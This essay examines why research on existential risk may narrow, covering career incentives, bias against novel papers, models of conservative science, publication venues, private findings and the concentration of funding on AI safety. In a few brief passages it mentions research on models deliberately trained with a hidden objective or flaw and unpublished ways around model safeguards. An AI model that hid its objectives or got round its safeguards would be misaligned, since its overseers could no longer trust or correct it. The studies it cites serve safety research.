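| Explicit goals in funding | Exploratory work is hard to sell |
| Focus on disciplines | Interdisciplinary work can harm a career |
| Informal gatekeeping, such as gossip | Even considering a radical idea can damage a reputation |
| Teaching | Students absorb a tacit consensus |
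| What laboratories pass on | Safe methods may be easier to copy than risky ones |

Currie calls his list of causes speculative and surely incomplete. He does not rank them, and some have more support than others. On the job market, he cites a *Nature* survey of more than 5,000 early-career scientists, in which three-quarters intended to stay in science. In the United Kingdom, only three or four in every hundred PhD students will get a permanent university post. Such competition might make a young scientist cautious, but the survey does not show which research she would have done if jobs were plentiful.

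Currie also mentions the Matthew effect, by which eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. This could reduce the variety of research even if editors were open to every kind of question. If two researchers propose equally unusual ideas and readers take up only those of the famous one, the other may reasonably conclude that unusual ideas go unrewarded.

### How unusual papers fare

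*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) examines how scientists choose problems in biomedical chemistry. It represents the field's knowledge as networks of chemicals and the relationships between them. Scientists can study known chemicals and relationships more deeply or introduce new ones. The mix of these strategies stayed very stable while chemical knowledge grew greatly. Papers that explored new relationships were rarer than those that kept to known ones. Other scientists were more likely to ignore them, but they were also more likely to have a high impact.

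According to *Unpacking the Essential Tension of Knowledge Recombination* (2023), the 2015 version of the study found that the rewards for risky work do not make up for the losses from rejection. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that ten safe projects produce eight papers with 10 citations each, while ten risky projects produce four papers with 16 citations each. The risky papers are cited more, but when unpublished projects are included, a safe project averages 8 citations and a risky one only 6.4. People who see only the published papers would think that risky work brings more citations and wonder why so few scientists do it.

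Recognition can also come too late to help a career. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, found that novel papers take longer to gain recognition and are less likely to be among the most cited when citations are counted over a short period. Novel papers also tend to appear in journals with a lower impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. A hiring committee that looks at recent citations and famous journals would undervalue researchers who write such papers, even if it had nothing against new ideas.

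In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang and colleagues studied 1,056,936 articles published in 2001 across all disciplines. They classed an article as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier article had combined, and gave more weight to combinations that were harder to make. They report that highly novel papers brought large gains to science despite a slow start.

This measure would work well for some existential risk research. A study of seaweed as food after a nuclear war might be the first to cite a journal of aquaculture alongside one on nuclear weapons. But a philosopher could completely restate a problem while citing only the usual journals, and the measure would miss it. The finding is therefore better evidence about new combinations of subjects than about problem-finding.

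A new paper may also get little attention because there are so many others. An immunologist's essay, *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, describes Chu and Evans's analysis of 90 million papers. As a field grows, new papers attract relatively fewer citations and scientists find it harder to challenge the established ones, probably because readers who cannot keep up with everything rely on the works they already know. The most-cited papers then stay the same for years, while the field looks very productive.

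The same few papers are unlikely to stay the most cited in the literature on catastrophic risk, which is still small. This is a more serious concern for AI safety, where the number of conference papers has grown very quickly. Growth alone doesn't show that it will happen, but researchers could check by comparing the most-cited safety papers from one year to the next.

*Pandora's Box* (2023) summarises another study, which used an index of how a new paper changes the pattern of later citations and found a relative decline in innovation across 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010. One explanation discussed in the study is that scientists have to learn more before reaching the frontier of their subject. Longer training could also partly explain why grant holders are older, so neither trend is clear evidence for the causes Stanford proposes.

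Incentives are easier to blame when researchers ignore something they could already study. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* found that many promising human genes remain unstudied even though the technology to study them exists. Its possible explanations include the career prospects of junior researchers and the availability of grants, but also existing knowledge and laboratory materials. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* found that new discoveries are more likely to draw on nearby knowledge. It suggests that this could be an unconscious shortcut, in which case a better job market would do little to change it.

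### Who gets a permanent job

In the 1950s and 1960s, entomologists at the University of Chicago put two species of flour beetle into jars with plenty of food and space. One species died out in each jar, but it was not always the same one, although the entomologists had expected the fitter species to win every time. The beetles ate the other species' eggs more readily than their own, so whichever species became more common gained a further advantage.

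*Beetles* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2017) applies the same idea to academic promotion. In the model, every scientist believes either an old theory or a new and better one, and never switches. Students adopt their supervisor's theory, and a randomly chosen tenured scientist later decides whether they get a permanent job. Believers in the new theory tend to do better research, but evaluators favour candidates who share their own theory.

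Suppose a new theory is better than the old one, and unbiased evaluators would give tenure to 60% of candidates who hold the new theory and 50% of those who hold the old one. Bias adds 10 percentage points for a candidate who agrees with the evaluator and subtracts 10 for one who doesn't. If the evaluators are tenured scientists and a tenth of them hold the new theory, its candidates succeed 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 52% of the time. Candidates with the old theory succeed 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 58% of the time, so the new theory loses ground even though its supporters do better work.

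In general, the new theory gains ground when

a − b > 2e(1 − 2s)

where a and b are the unbiased chances of tenure for supporters of the new and old theories, e is the bias, and s is the new theory's share of tenured scientists. With the numbers above, the new theory spreads only if it starts with more than 25% of them. But suppose a better experiment exposes the faults of the old theory, so that only 30% of its supporters would get tenure from unbiased evaluators. The new theory then spreads from any starting share, although the evaluators are as biased as before. Akerlof and Michaillat compare this to Galileo's telescopes, which made it much harder to explain away observations that did not fit the old astronomy.

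Existential risk research probably resembles the first case more than the second, because few observations can disprove a theory of an unprecedented catastrophe. The forum post *Science advances one funeral at a time* describes a similar difficulty: scientists can compare the quality of work within one framework fairly easily, but can hardly compare the frameworks themselves. The unpopular theory isn't necessarily the better one, though, because favouritism in a field with weak tests can protect a good theory as easily as a bad one.

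The model also leaves out evaluators from other fields and people who change their minds. Wu, O'Connor and Smaldino (2022), in *The Cultural Evolution of Science*, describe a later version in which scholars from neighbouring fields judge some of the candidates. Because these scholars have different biases, better methods can begin to spread. Researchers on existential risk are often judged by people from other fields, which may help them when their own colleagues agree too much.

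### What successful laboratories pass on

Research habits, including bad ones, can spread even if no scientist deliberately adopts them to get ahead. Wu and colleagues describe a model by Smaldino and McElreath in which laboratories differ in how carefully they test hypotheses. In the model, careless laboratories publish more positive results, including false ones, and so train more of the next generation of scientists.

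O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, adapted this model to ask what happens to risky research. She starts with 100 laboratories, each equally likely to be conservative or risky. A conservative laboratory succeeds 80% of the time and earns 1 unit of credit per success. Each risky laboratory has its own success rate, which is usually low and sometimes zero, but it earns more credit per success, between 2 and 20 units depending on the version of the model.

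In each round, every laboratory works on a project. The program then draws a random sample of laboratories and closes the oldest one in it. To replace it, the program draws another sample, and the laboratory in that sample with the most accumulated credit produces a new one of the same type, as when a successful professor's student starts a group. O'Connor ran each version 1,000 times, with 1,000 rounds per run.

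Risky research did better than its average results would suggest. In one version, a risky success earned 10 units and students inherited none of their supervisor's success rate. The average risky laboratory could expect to earn 0.5 units a round, compared with 0.8 for a conservative one, yet the two types won equally often. This happened because only the most successful laboratories left many successors, and the best risky laboratories succeeded up to 18% of the time, which gave them an expected 1.8 units a round. When the reward for a risky success was nearly 16 units, the two types had equal average earnings and risky research won every time.

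For the same reason, stronger competition favoured risk. In larger samples, a laboratory is less likely to come first by luck, and the top places usually go to risky laboratories. This contradicts Stanford's suggestion that fierce competition makes science more conservative. O'Connor is cautious about this result, partly because young scientists in the model do not need to publish quickly to get a job.

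Inheritance matters because a student can continue conservative research more easily than risky research. An economist's student can build another version of her supervisor's model, but Einstein's student cannot count on repeating his success. In O'Connor's test of this, where a risky success earned 7 units, the best risky laboratory could expect 1.26 units a round, but a student with a randomly chosen success rate could expect only about 0.36. When students seldom inherited their supervisor's success rate, conservative research usually took over. When they usually inherited it, risky research did much better, but it also became less risky on average because the laboratories that spread were those that often succeeded.

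O'Connor's model shows how conservatism could arise, but not how much of it arises this way. Wu and colleagues, including O'Connor, say that models of this kind have led to relatively little new empirical work. The model probably fits university AI laboratories, whose students go on to lead their own groups, better than it fits small institutes that train few successors. In the model, a new laboratory also replaces every one that closes, but no similar institute automatically took the Future of Humanity Institute's place when it closed. A small field can therefore lose an unusual approach even if the people who used it were successful.

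### Can credit reward mavericks?

If scientists want credit and ambitious work earns a lot of it, some of them may have good reason to take risks. Heesen, in *The credit incentive to be a maverick*, examines this possibility. He defines a maverick as someone who works on projects with a high risk and a high reward. Every scientist in his model has to balance the impact of a project, its chance of success and the speed at which she can finish it. Her expected credit per year is

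credit = impact × chance of success × projects per year

as long as credit is proportional to impact. A scientist who finishes two projects a year, each with a 50% chance of success and an impact of 4, can expect 4 × 0.5 × 2 = 4 units of credit a year.

Heesen proves that under fairly general assumptions, each scientist has exactly one best choice, which depends on her own strengths. He thinks these strengths stay roughly the same throughout a career. In his example, one scientist does best with a 52% chance of success and an impact of 0.38, and another with a 38% chance and an impact of 0.52. The desire for credit therefore gives the second scientist a good reason to be bolder than the first, rather than making everyone cautious.

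This defence of credit is weaker than it may seem, because there is no reason to expect the right number of scientists to have a talent for bold work. A funder could offer extra prizes for important discoveries. When Heesen makes credit proportional to the square of impact, the first scientist's best choice rises to an impact of 0.53 and the second's to 0.64. Both become bolder, but two scientists with the same strengths would still make the same choice. If a field needs some people to explore and others to check details, larger prizes cannot divide them between these roles. Larger prizes might also upset how scientists divide themselves between problems, which Strevens argued works best when credit is proportional to impact.

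Scientists in Heesen's model care about their average credit over time, but real scientists need another job when their first contract ends. Suppose a postdoc has three years and can do one safe project a year, each with an 80% chance of earning 1 unit of credit. Her expected total is 2.4 units. If she instead spent all three years on a risky project with a 30% chance of earning 10 units, her expected total would be 3. The risky project is better by Heesen's standard, but it has a 70% chance of leaving her with no publication, compared with less than 1% for the three safe projects. If one publication is enough to get the next job, she should choose the safe projects. A professor with tenure could sensibly choose the risky one. Credit may therefore reward scientists for being mavericks mainly after they have built careers on cautious work.

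### Journals, conferences and forums

None of these studies measured existential risk research separately. Researchers have counted where people in the field publish and which methods they use, but nobody seems to have followed the field's unusual papers from submission to citation, or checked whether their authors later found jobs. The evidence for delayed recognition, favouritism in promotion and the spread of safe methods between laboratories comes from other sciences or from models, so it is an inference that they occur in this field too.

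The field has no established journal of its own, so its researchers publish in the journals of other subjects. The classification of global catastrophic risks by Avin and others appeared in *Futures*. Currie, O'Connor and Heesen published the papers discussed here in the same special issue of a journal on the history and philosophy of science, as the contents page of *Creativity in Science* shows. This could preserve variety because no single group of editors decides what counts as existential risk research. But authors have to present each question as a contribution to some other subject. For example, referees in either security studies or computer science may consider half of a paper comparing nuclear war with AI irrelevant to their field.

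A dedicated journal would give researchers somewhere to publish such work, but its editors could also impose their own idea of the field. The literature on catastrophic risk became more varied up to 2023 without one, so the lack of a journal cannot have been a decisive obstacle. Some good papers may still have gone unwritten because researchers had nowhere suitable to submit them.

Machine learning conferences have fixed deadlines and strict page limits, which suit results that a team can produce in a few months and explain in about ten pages. A new benchmark fits this format more easily than a long argument about whether the field has misunderstood the problem. The format may help explain why so few of the safety papers in Silva's count include studies of people.

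The conferences are probably not the whole explanation, because such studies are much more common among the ethics papers in the same count. Referees evidently accept this kind of evidence at least sometimes, unless most of the ethics papers came from a few unusually tolerant conferences. Safety researchers may seldom submit such studies because they lack the training or expect a rejection. Telling these causes apart would require comparing the papers researchers submitted with those referees accepted.

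Authors can publish an essay on an online forum such as the AI Alignment Forum in a day and get replies within hours. Wentworth's complaint about the field and Gao's answer would have been hard to publish as conference papers. Authors can also post half-finished ideas and failed attempts, which are useful for problem-finding. Much technical work on AI safety appears only on such forums.

University hiring committees probably give forum posts little weight. If so, a young researcher who wants a professorship has to rewrite her ideas for a journal or work on different ones. Forum posts may count for much more at an AI company or an independent institute, where colleagues read the forums. Nobody seems to have measured how much the posts affect hiring in either setting.

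Forums may also narrow research. Readers vote on posts, and posts with more votes are usually easier to find, which gives authors a reason to write what regular readers like. This resembles the pressure to conform in Weatherall and O'Connor's model, but whether it reduces variety on the forums is an open question. Variety is also harder to measure when research is split between forums and conferences. If theorists moved to forums while experimenters stayed at conferences, the conferences would look narrower even if the field had not changed.

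### Findings that stay private

Some findings never become papers because publishing them could do harm. A biologist who finds a way to make a virus more contagious may decide not to describe it, and an AI researcher may keep quiet about a reliable way around a model's safeguards. Companies may also withhold a safety result because it would reveal how they train their products. These decisions can be right, but they leave other researchers with a misleading picture of what people have tried. If three companies separately find that the same safety method fails and none publishes the result, a fourth may waste months on it.

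Secrecy can also harm the researcher's career. Someone who spends two years of a three-year contract on work she cannot publish has only one year of visible results when she applies for her next job. Careful scientists might therefore avoid dangerous subjects and leave them to people who are more willing to publish. Employers could ask trusted colleagues to assess the private work, but only a few people could then judge its quality.

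Scientists may also keep quiet about dangers they could safely discuss. Currie points out that a scientist who warns about a new technology in her own field takes a professional risk, because researchers and funding can quickly leave a subject that starts to look illegitimate. Her colleagues may therefore have reasons to discourage the warning even if they think she is right, and the people who understand a technology best would then have the most to lose by studying its risks.

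Counts of published papers cannot show how common any of this is. An anonymous survey of researchers could cover the projects they kept private, the projects they abandoned because they could not publish, and the warnings they decided not to give. The answers would be imperfect, but they would help distinguish questions nobody has studied from questions people have studied in private.

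## Funders and employers

Existential risk research depends heavily on a few wealthy donors. A university department can usually rely on tuition fees and government grants, but a small institute may get most of its income from one fund. If that fund changes its priorities, the institute may have to stop working on its questions within a year, however good its publications are.

### Who pays

The largest donor is probably Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it directed over $1 billion in 2025, up more than 50% from 2024. That total includes money for work on malaria vaccines, housing policy and farm animals. Its spending on technical AI safety rose much faster, from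 $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, in more than 200 grants.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund evaluates applications on behalf of donors, chiefly the technology investor Jaan Tallinn. It expects to distribute $63.64 million from its main round of 2026, more than twice the upper end of its own estimate. The figure was $34.92 million in 2025 (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025) and $19.86 million in 2024 (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024).

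Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor to the 2026 round, so the field's two best-known sources of money now share a donor. Applicants still gain something from being able to apply to both, because different people evaluate the proposals.

AI companies employ many safety researchers but seldom publish what they spend on them. Governments pay for most research on climate and infectious disease. In 2023 the British government provided an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and in 2025 the institute announced a programme of more than £15 million in grants for alignment research.

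By 1 December 2021, according to Cremer and Kemp, Open Philanthropy had granted $196 million for risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemics, and $37 million for other work on global catastrophic risks. AI therefore already had 59% of the money in these three categories. The amounts were much smaller then, and the technical AI safety grants of 2025 alone come to four-fifths of that $196 million.

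### Two donors who left

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and planned to give away at least $100 million that year. It was unusually open to unfamiliar projects because it invited ideas from the public and gave many outsiders budgets for making grants. On 10 November 2022 its staff resigned, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some researchers never received money the fund had promised them, and others faced the possibility that FTX's creditors would reclaim grants they had already received.

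Other donors could not easily fill the gap. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving rose from $16 million in 2022 to $33 million in 2023, according to a copy of its figures on Longterm Wiki, but that increase was small compared with what the Future Fund had planned to give.

The MacArthur Foundation left nuclear work more slowly. It had supported the field for more than 40 years and was one of its most important donors, according to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*. In 2021 its board decided to stop this funding by the end of 2023. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone’s Final Grantees* describes 42 final grants totaling over $30 million. Staff also helped grantees look for other donors.

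The MacArthur Foundation's stated reason for leaving the nuclear field was lack of progress. Its *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* cites a strategy review that concluded the programme would not meet its ambitious goals in the time available. The programme had recently concentrated on reducing the use of highly enriched uranium and plutonium. An external evaluation cast doubt on whether this strategy would achieve its aims, but it did not set out to assess the nuclear field as a whole. The foundation may have had other grounds for leaving, but a disappointing result for one strategy is weak evidence against working on nuclear war at all.

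A later evaluation for the MacArthur Foundation found that many core organisations had made progress on their finances, but that the programme had ended "at a sensitive moment". Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* reports that grantees thought nuclear security faced the most acute difficulties of the fields MacArthur was leaving.

The damage is hard to measure. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question for forecasters, gives annual totals of $83.7 million in 2018, $49.8 million in 2019, $33.5 million in 2020 and $27.2 million in 2021. Most of the fall came before MacArthur announced its exit. Part of it may reflect how grants are recorded, since a database that counts a three-year grant in the year of the award will show a peak followed by a slump, and donors may report recent grants late. Nothing in MacArthur's explanation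 suggests that it left nuclear work to fund AI.

### Has AI taken money from other risks?

When Jehn and colleagues' review of the field came out in 2025, a commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum summary of it compared the paper to a requiem. The commenter wrote that every researcher on non-AI risks they had spoken to in the past year or so was worried about the field's future. They also warned that if AI had not caused a disaster in five years, most of the organisations working on other risks might have closed by then.

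The main example is ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a nuclear winter, a severe pandemic or a collapse of infrastructure. In *ALLFED emergency appeal*, Denkenberger (2025) asked for $800,000 to avoid halving the organisation's budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had provided most of ALLFED's money for years, but at the end of 2024 ALLFED learned that it would get far less. Denkenberger attributes this to the fund's shift towards AI safety. Open Philanthropy had never supported ALLFED. When several readers asked why, its teams considered the appeal and decided that ALLFED did not fit their programmes, but gave no more specific reason.

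Denkenberger co-founded ALLFED, so he is hardly neutral, but anyone can check the Survival and Flourishing Fund's published list of grants. The table compares ALLFED with two related biosecurity organisations, SecureBio and SecureDNA. The 2023 total is the sum of the grants listed for that year's two rounds, and some of the later money depends on other donors matching it.

| Year | All grants in the main rounds | ALLFED | SecureBio and SecureDNA |
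|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $31.2 million | $1,159,000 (3.7%) | $1,383,000 (4.4%) |
| 2024 | $19.0 million | $113,000 (0.6%) | $382,000 (2.0%) |
| 2025 | $34.3 million | $30,000 (0.1%) | $2,254,000 (6.6%) |
| 2026 | $63.6 million | $673,000 (1.1%) | $1,619,000 (2.5%) |

ALLFED's grants fell by 97% in two years while the fund's total grew slightly, which supports Denkenberger's account of his own organisation. By contrast, grants to the two biosecurity organisations fell in 2024 but rose above their 2023 level in 2025.

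ALLFED's funding also recovered somewhat in 2026, when Moskovitz gave $562,000 of the $673,000 it received. His foundation had supplied most of the money for the organisation that never funded ALLFED. The recovery came after June 2025, when ALLFED had expected to cut its staff.

The way the fund makes decisions may explain some of these swings. Each evaluator estimates how much good another dollar would do for each applicant at different levels of funding. The donor makes similar estimates of how much money to entrust to each evaluator, and software simulates many ways of delegating it. In 2025 there were twelve evaluators in three groups. ALLFED's $30,000 came entirely from a group of three recruited to consider AI and freedom, and the six in the main group recommended nothing for ALLFED. This method adds variety by letting a few enthusiasts support a project that most evaluators would reject.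 But the evaluators change from round to round, and a project may lose its grant when its enthusiasts leave.

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a forum post, sorted 89 organisations by the work they had done in the previous two years. Some organisations worked in two areas, which made exact figures impossible, so the post averaged a low and a high estimate for each area.

| Area | Estimated funding | Share |
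|---|---|---|
| AI | $29.4 million | 86% |
| Biosecurity | $2.6 million | 7% |
| Other catastrophic risks | $0.2 million | 0.5% |
| Everything else | $2.1 million | 6% |

This is 1.7 effective areas out of four by the entropy formula. According to the post, the fund used to spread its money more widely, including on nuclear war and general resilience, but the post's author had not analysed earlier years as carefully.

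Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants have kept growing, from $99 million in December 2021 to more than $260 million in a later summary on Longterm Wiki. The two figures may not cover exactly the same categories, but such a large difference is probably real. Biosecurity therefore has more money than before from the larger of the two funds, although AI has grown faster. The researchers who have clearly lost funding study food supplies and nuclear war. The main known cause of the nuclear losses was MacArthur's departure.

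Most of the AI money also supports a wider range of work than the word "AI" suggests. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 list includes $807,000 for a centre that trains journalists, about $1.5 million for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems, and grants for lawyers and forecasters. In 2025 the fund also gave $258,000 for research led by Wentworth. The fund has therefore concentrated on one hazard but paid for several ways of addressing it and for some of the field's internal critics.

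In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund opened additional rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each worth $2 million to $4 million, partly to diversify what it supports. It plans to announce the results by the end of November. None of these rounds is specifically for work on nuclear war or food after a disaster, and the fund says it is particularly interested in climate and animal projects that involve AI.

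### Why a donor might choose one cause

A donor can be right to put nearly everything into AI. Suppose she has $100 million to divide among AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and gives them weights of 60, 25 and 15, based on how much good the same sum would do in each if all three had equal funding. The best split depends on how quickly the value of extra money falls as a cause receives more.

If it never falls, economists say that returns are constant. With a, p and n for the money given to AI, pandemics and nuclear war, the total value is

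60a + 25p + 15n

and every dollar moved from another cause to AI raises it. She should put all $100 million into AI, and would do so even if the weights were 35, 33 and 32.

Now suppose that each doubling of a cause's money adds the same amount of value. Going from $1 million to $2 million is then worth as much as going from $50 million to $100 million, and the total value is

60 ln a + 25 ln p + 15 ln n

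An extra dollar for AI now adds 60/a, an extra dollar for pandemics adds 25/p, and one for nuclear war adds 15/n. If these amounts differ, she can do better by moving money to the cause where the next dollar adds most. She should stop when

60/a = 25/p = 15/n

which happens at $60 million, $25 million and $15 million. With logarithmic returns, the best split is always proportional to the weights.

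Many possibilities lie between these two. If value grows with the square root of the money, for instance, the best split is proportional to the squares of the weights.

| Returns | AI | Pandemics | Nuclear war | Effective causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | $100 million | $0 | $0 | 1.0 |
| Square root | $81 million | $14 million | $5 million | 1.8 |
| Logarithmic | $60 million | $25 million | $15 million | 2.6 |

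Two donors with identical views about the dangers can make very different grants if they disagree about how quickly returns diminish. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave AI about 180 times as much as it gave catastrophic risks other than AI and pandemics. If it were the only donor, this would imply that it considered AI about 180 times as important if returns were logarithmic, but only about 14 times as important if they followed a square root.

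Constant returns are plausible for a small donor, whose money hardly changes a cause's total funding. They are less plausible for a whole field, since the best researchers usually get the first grants. Assuming logarithmic returns makes the first few dollars for any cause almost infinitely valuable, but in practice a few thousand dollars may achieve nothing until there is enough to hire a team.

A donor's best allocation also depends on what other donors give. A donor who thinks AI is the greatest danger may have good reason to spend everything on other risks if AI is already well funded. Suppose that others have given $75 million to AI, $4 million to pandemics and $1 million to nuclear war, and a new donor with logarithmic returns and the same weights has $20 million. The ideal split of the combined $100 million is still 60/25/15, but AI already has more than its $60 million. The new donor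 should therefore give nothing to AI, $11.6 million to pandemics and $8.4 million to nuclear war.

Denkenberger makes much the same argument for ALLFED. He agrees that AI safety should get more money in total, but thinks that at current funding levels an extra dollar does about as much good for resilience as for AI safety. He notes that ALLFED's annual needs are less than 1% of what effective altruists give to AI safety. Suppose AI safety is four times as important as food resilience but gets a hundred times the money. With logarithmic returns, the next dollar would do 25 times as much good for food resilience. But that figure comes almost entirely from the assumed returns, and a donor who thinks ALLFED's plans would not work after a real disaster could reasonably reject it.

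He adds that AI might cause the disasters ALLFED prepares for, by raising nuclear tensions, making pathogens easier to engineer, or helping attackers shut down power grids. If so, a donor who expects dangerous AI soon has another reason to fund resilience. This is probably his best argument, since donors can accept it without worrying less about AI.

Coefficient Giving has traditionally tried to equalise the value of the last dollar within causes, and sometimes across them, which should spread out its grants if returns diminish. But its staff are short of time, which favours large organisations that already exist. If checking a grant takes two weeks regardless of its size, an evaluator can give away $10 million in ten weeks through five grants of $2 million, but would need almost two years to do so through fifty grants of $200,000. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes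 that helping to create new organisations takes far more work per dollar at first but can bring greater returns later.

### Questions that fail the tractability test

Effective altruists also ask how tractable a problem is, meaning roughly how much of it more money would solve. This is a sensible question about vaccines, but an evaluator can't estimate what fraction of a problem a project would solve when nobody has stated the problem clearly. She may give the project a low score simply because she has no estimate.

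Suppose a donor has $10 million for a remedy that produces 1 unit of benefit per million dollars if people have understood the problem correctly, and none otherwise. She thinks there is a 70% chance that they have understood it. If she spends everything on the remedy, she can expect 0.7 × 10 = 7 units of benefit.

She could instead spend $1 million on a study of whether the problem has been misstated. If it has, there is a 50% chance that the study will reveal this and lead to a remedy that works equally well. She can then expect 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 units from the cases where the original statement was right and 0.3 × 0.5 × 9 = 1.35 units from those where the study corrects it, for a total of 7.65. The study is therefore worth paying for, although it solves no part of the problem. If its chance of revealing a mistake were below about 26%, she would do better to spend everything on the remedy.

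The calculation also assumes that the donor will change her funding if the study's results give her reason to. A donor may be unable to act on the results if her programmes are fixed or her grantees have all trained in one method.

In early 2025 Coefficient Giving concluded that technical AI safety no longer lacked useful research paradigms and that the main shortages were now money and talented people. It therefore invited proposals on a list of priority directions and sped up its approvals. Tripling the budget was an obvious step if that judgement is right, but if Wentworth is right that the field is still short of good paradigms, the new money will mostly fund more of the easier work. In his letter, Berger attributes the change to more capable AI systems, which have made safety experiments more tractable, but he offers little evidence that these experiments address the hardest problems.

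Coefficient Giving does consider broader questions. It spreads its AI grants over several approaches and has no single theory of how to make AI go well. But three of its longest-serving AI strategy researchers left in 2025. Berger is glad that other organisations now do such work. He may rebuild a research team because he sees a large gap between a good theoretical paper and a plan for spending money. That gap may be one reason problem-finding gets less funding than its results justify.

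### What grants do to research

Past funding decisions can also keep money where it is. Nautilus' *Why Is Biomedical Research So Conservative?* describes a study by Lixia Yao and colleagues, which found that earlier allocations influenced American spending on disease research far more than current health needs did. Some of this is reasonable, since a disease with many trained researchers may be a good place to spend the next dollar. But it also means a disease can remain neglected mainly because nobody funded research on it before.

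In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), the economists Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso studied how the terms of a grant affect the questions scientists choose. They compared investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on ordinary grants from the US National Institutes of Health. The institute funds people rather than projects, supports them for several years, and tolerates early failure. Its investigators produced more very highly cited papers, but also more that did unusually badly, and they were more likely to move into new topics. The institute did not choose its investigators at random, so it may have been good at spotting people who were about to do bold work, although the economists tried to correct for this.

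Most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants are for "general support", so recipients are free to change direction, as they are with the Howard Hughes grants. But they have to apply again in each round, and ALLFED's experience shows that a team can lose nine-tenths of its grant from one year to the next. A team facing that risk may not have much time to explore new directions.

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and Riedl randomly assigned medical research proposals to evaluators. The evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. The random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of successful and unsuccessful applicants. The lower scores for novel proposals may still have been justified if novel projects fail more often. The result about expertise also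 suggests a problem for a small field, where the people who know most about a proposal may judge it most harshly.

A donor can offer money for research on a neglected question, but persuading scientists to change subjects is expensive. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied National Institutes of Health calls that set aside money for particular subjects, and found that it takes a substantial amount of funding to move a scientist even a little way from her usual topics. Someone who studies volcanoes, for example, might have to learn about grain markets. This expense also makes it hard to reverse a decision to withdraw funding. When a donor stops paying for a subject, its researchers can leave within months, and a donor who wants to revive the work may have to pay them much more to come back, or train new ones.

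### Companies as employers

AI companies compete with other employers for safety researchers. Some of the people Coefficient Giving tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year at a large AI company, and think safety work there would do about as much good as making grants. Coefficient Giving does not plan to match those offers, though it is considering higher pay. University departments and small institutes can offer even less.

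Companies also have the newest models and the computing power to study them. This makes them the best place to work on some questions, and a few can hardly be studied anywhere else. But a company has more reason to study failures that would embarrass it or annoy its customers than dangers that arise from the whole industry.

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They also considered which subjects the companies had a commercial reason to study, since companies may keep some research private. They identified three subjects with few or no papers where they did not expect the companies' incentives to improve much:

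- model organisms, one of the lines of work that Gao suggested;
- safety when many AI systems interact;
- designs that would make AI systems safe from the start.

The 2024 report "Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies" concluded that progress might be slow in three areas unless governments, universities or philanthropists paid for it: model organisms (models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it), the safety of interactions between AI systems, and AI designed from the start to be safe. For model organisms, this already looks too pessimistic. In 2025, for example, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked several teams to discover what it was. The predictions for the other two areas make more sense. A company can test its own model much more easily than it can test what happens when its model deals with a competitor's, and a radically different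 design could make its existing products obsolete.

An employer can narrow research without forbidding anything. Suppose a company's safety team has ten people, and product managers need answers from it before each release. If each release takes six team members three months and there are three releases a year, the team spends 54 of its 120 person-months on questions someone else chose. Members may be free to choose the rest of their work, but they have less time for it when the company releases products more often. Some of the release work will still be valuable, because it deals with systems that people use.

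### Training new researchers

Field-building is spending on training, fellowships, events and institutions meant to enlarge a research community. It can start cheaply. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became the MATS training programme, which began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. According to Coefficient Giving, MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people and accepts 4–7% of applicants. Coefficient Giving also says MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

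Many graduates of donor-funded training programs work for large AI companies, so donors are paying to train researchers whose questions the companies will later choose. This may be a good use of the money if the graduates make the companies more careful, but it adds less to independent research than one would expect from the number of graduates.

A programme this selective also has considerable influence over what the next generation thinks is worth studying. With twenty applicants for each place, mentors can easily pick those who already want to work on the mentors' questions.

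Ahmed and colleagues (2024) make a broader criticism in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one community, which sustains itself by recruiting members and producing knowledge at the same time. They examine career advice, online forums, AI forecasts, safety research and prize competitions. For example, someone might read a forecast that powerful AI is near, get career advice based on it, win a prize for an essay on the danger, and then do research that the next forecast cites. Each step would seem to confirm the others, although they might all depend on a few shared assumptions.

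Much of this description would fit any young field. Early molecular biologists also held summer courses, moved between a few laboratories and shared beliefs that outsiders doubted. A close community can be right, and this one took rapid progress in AI seriously before most academics did. Its members also disagree in public about how hard alignment is and whether most of their research is useful, as Wentworth and Gao did. But both sides could still assume that AI is the problem most worth working on, so their arguments do little to test that assumption.

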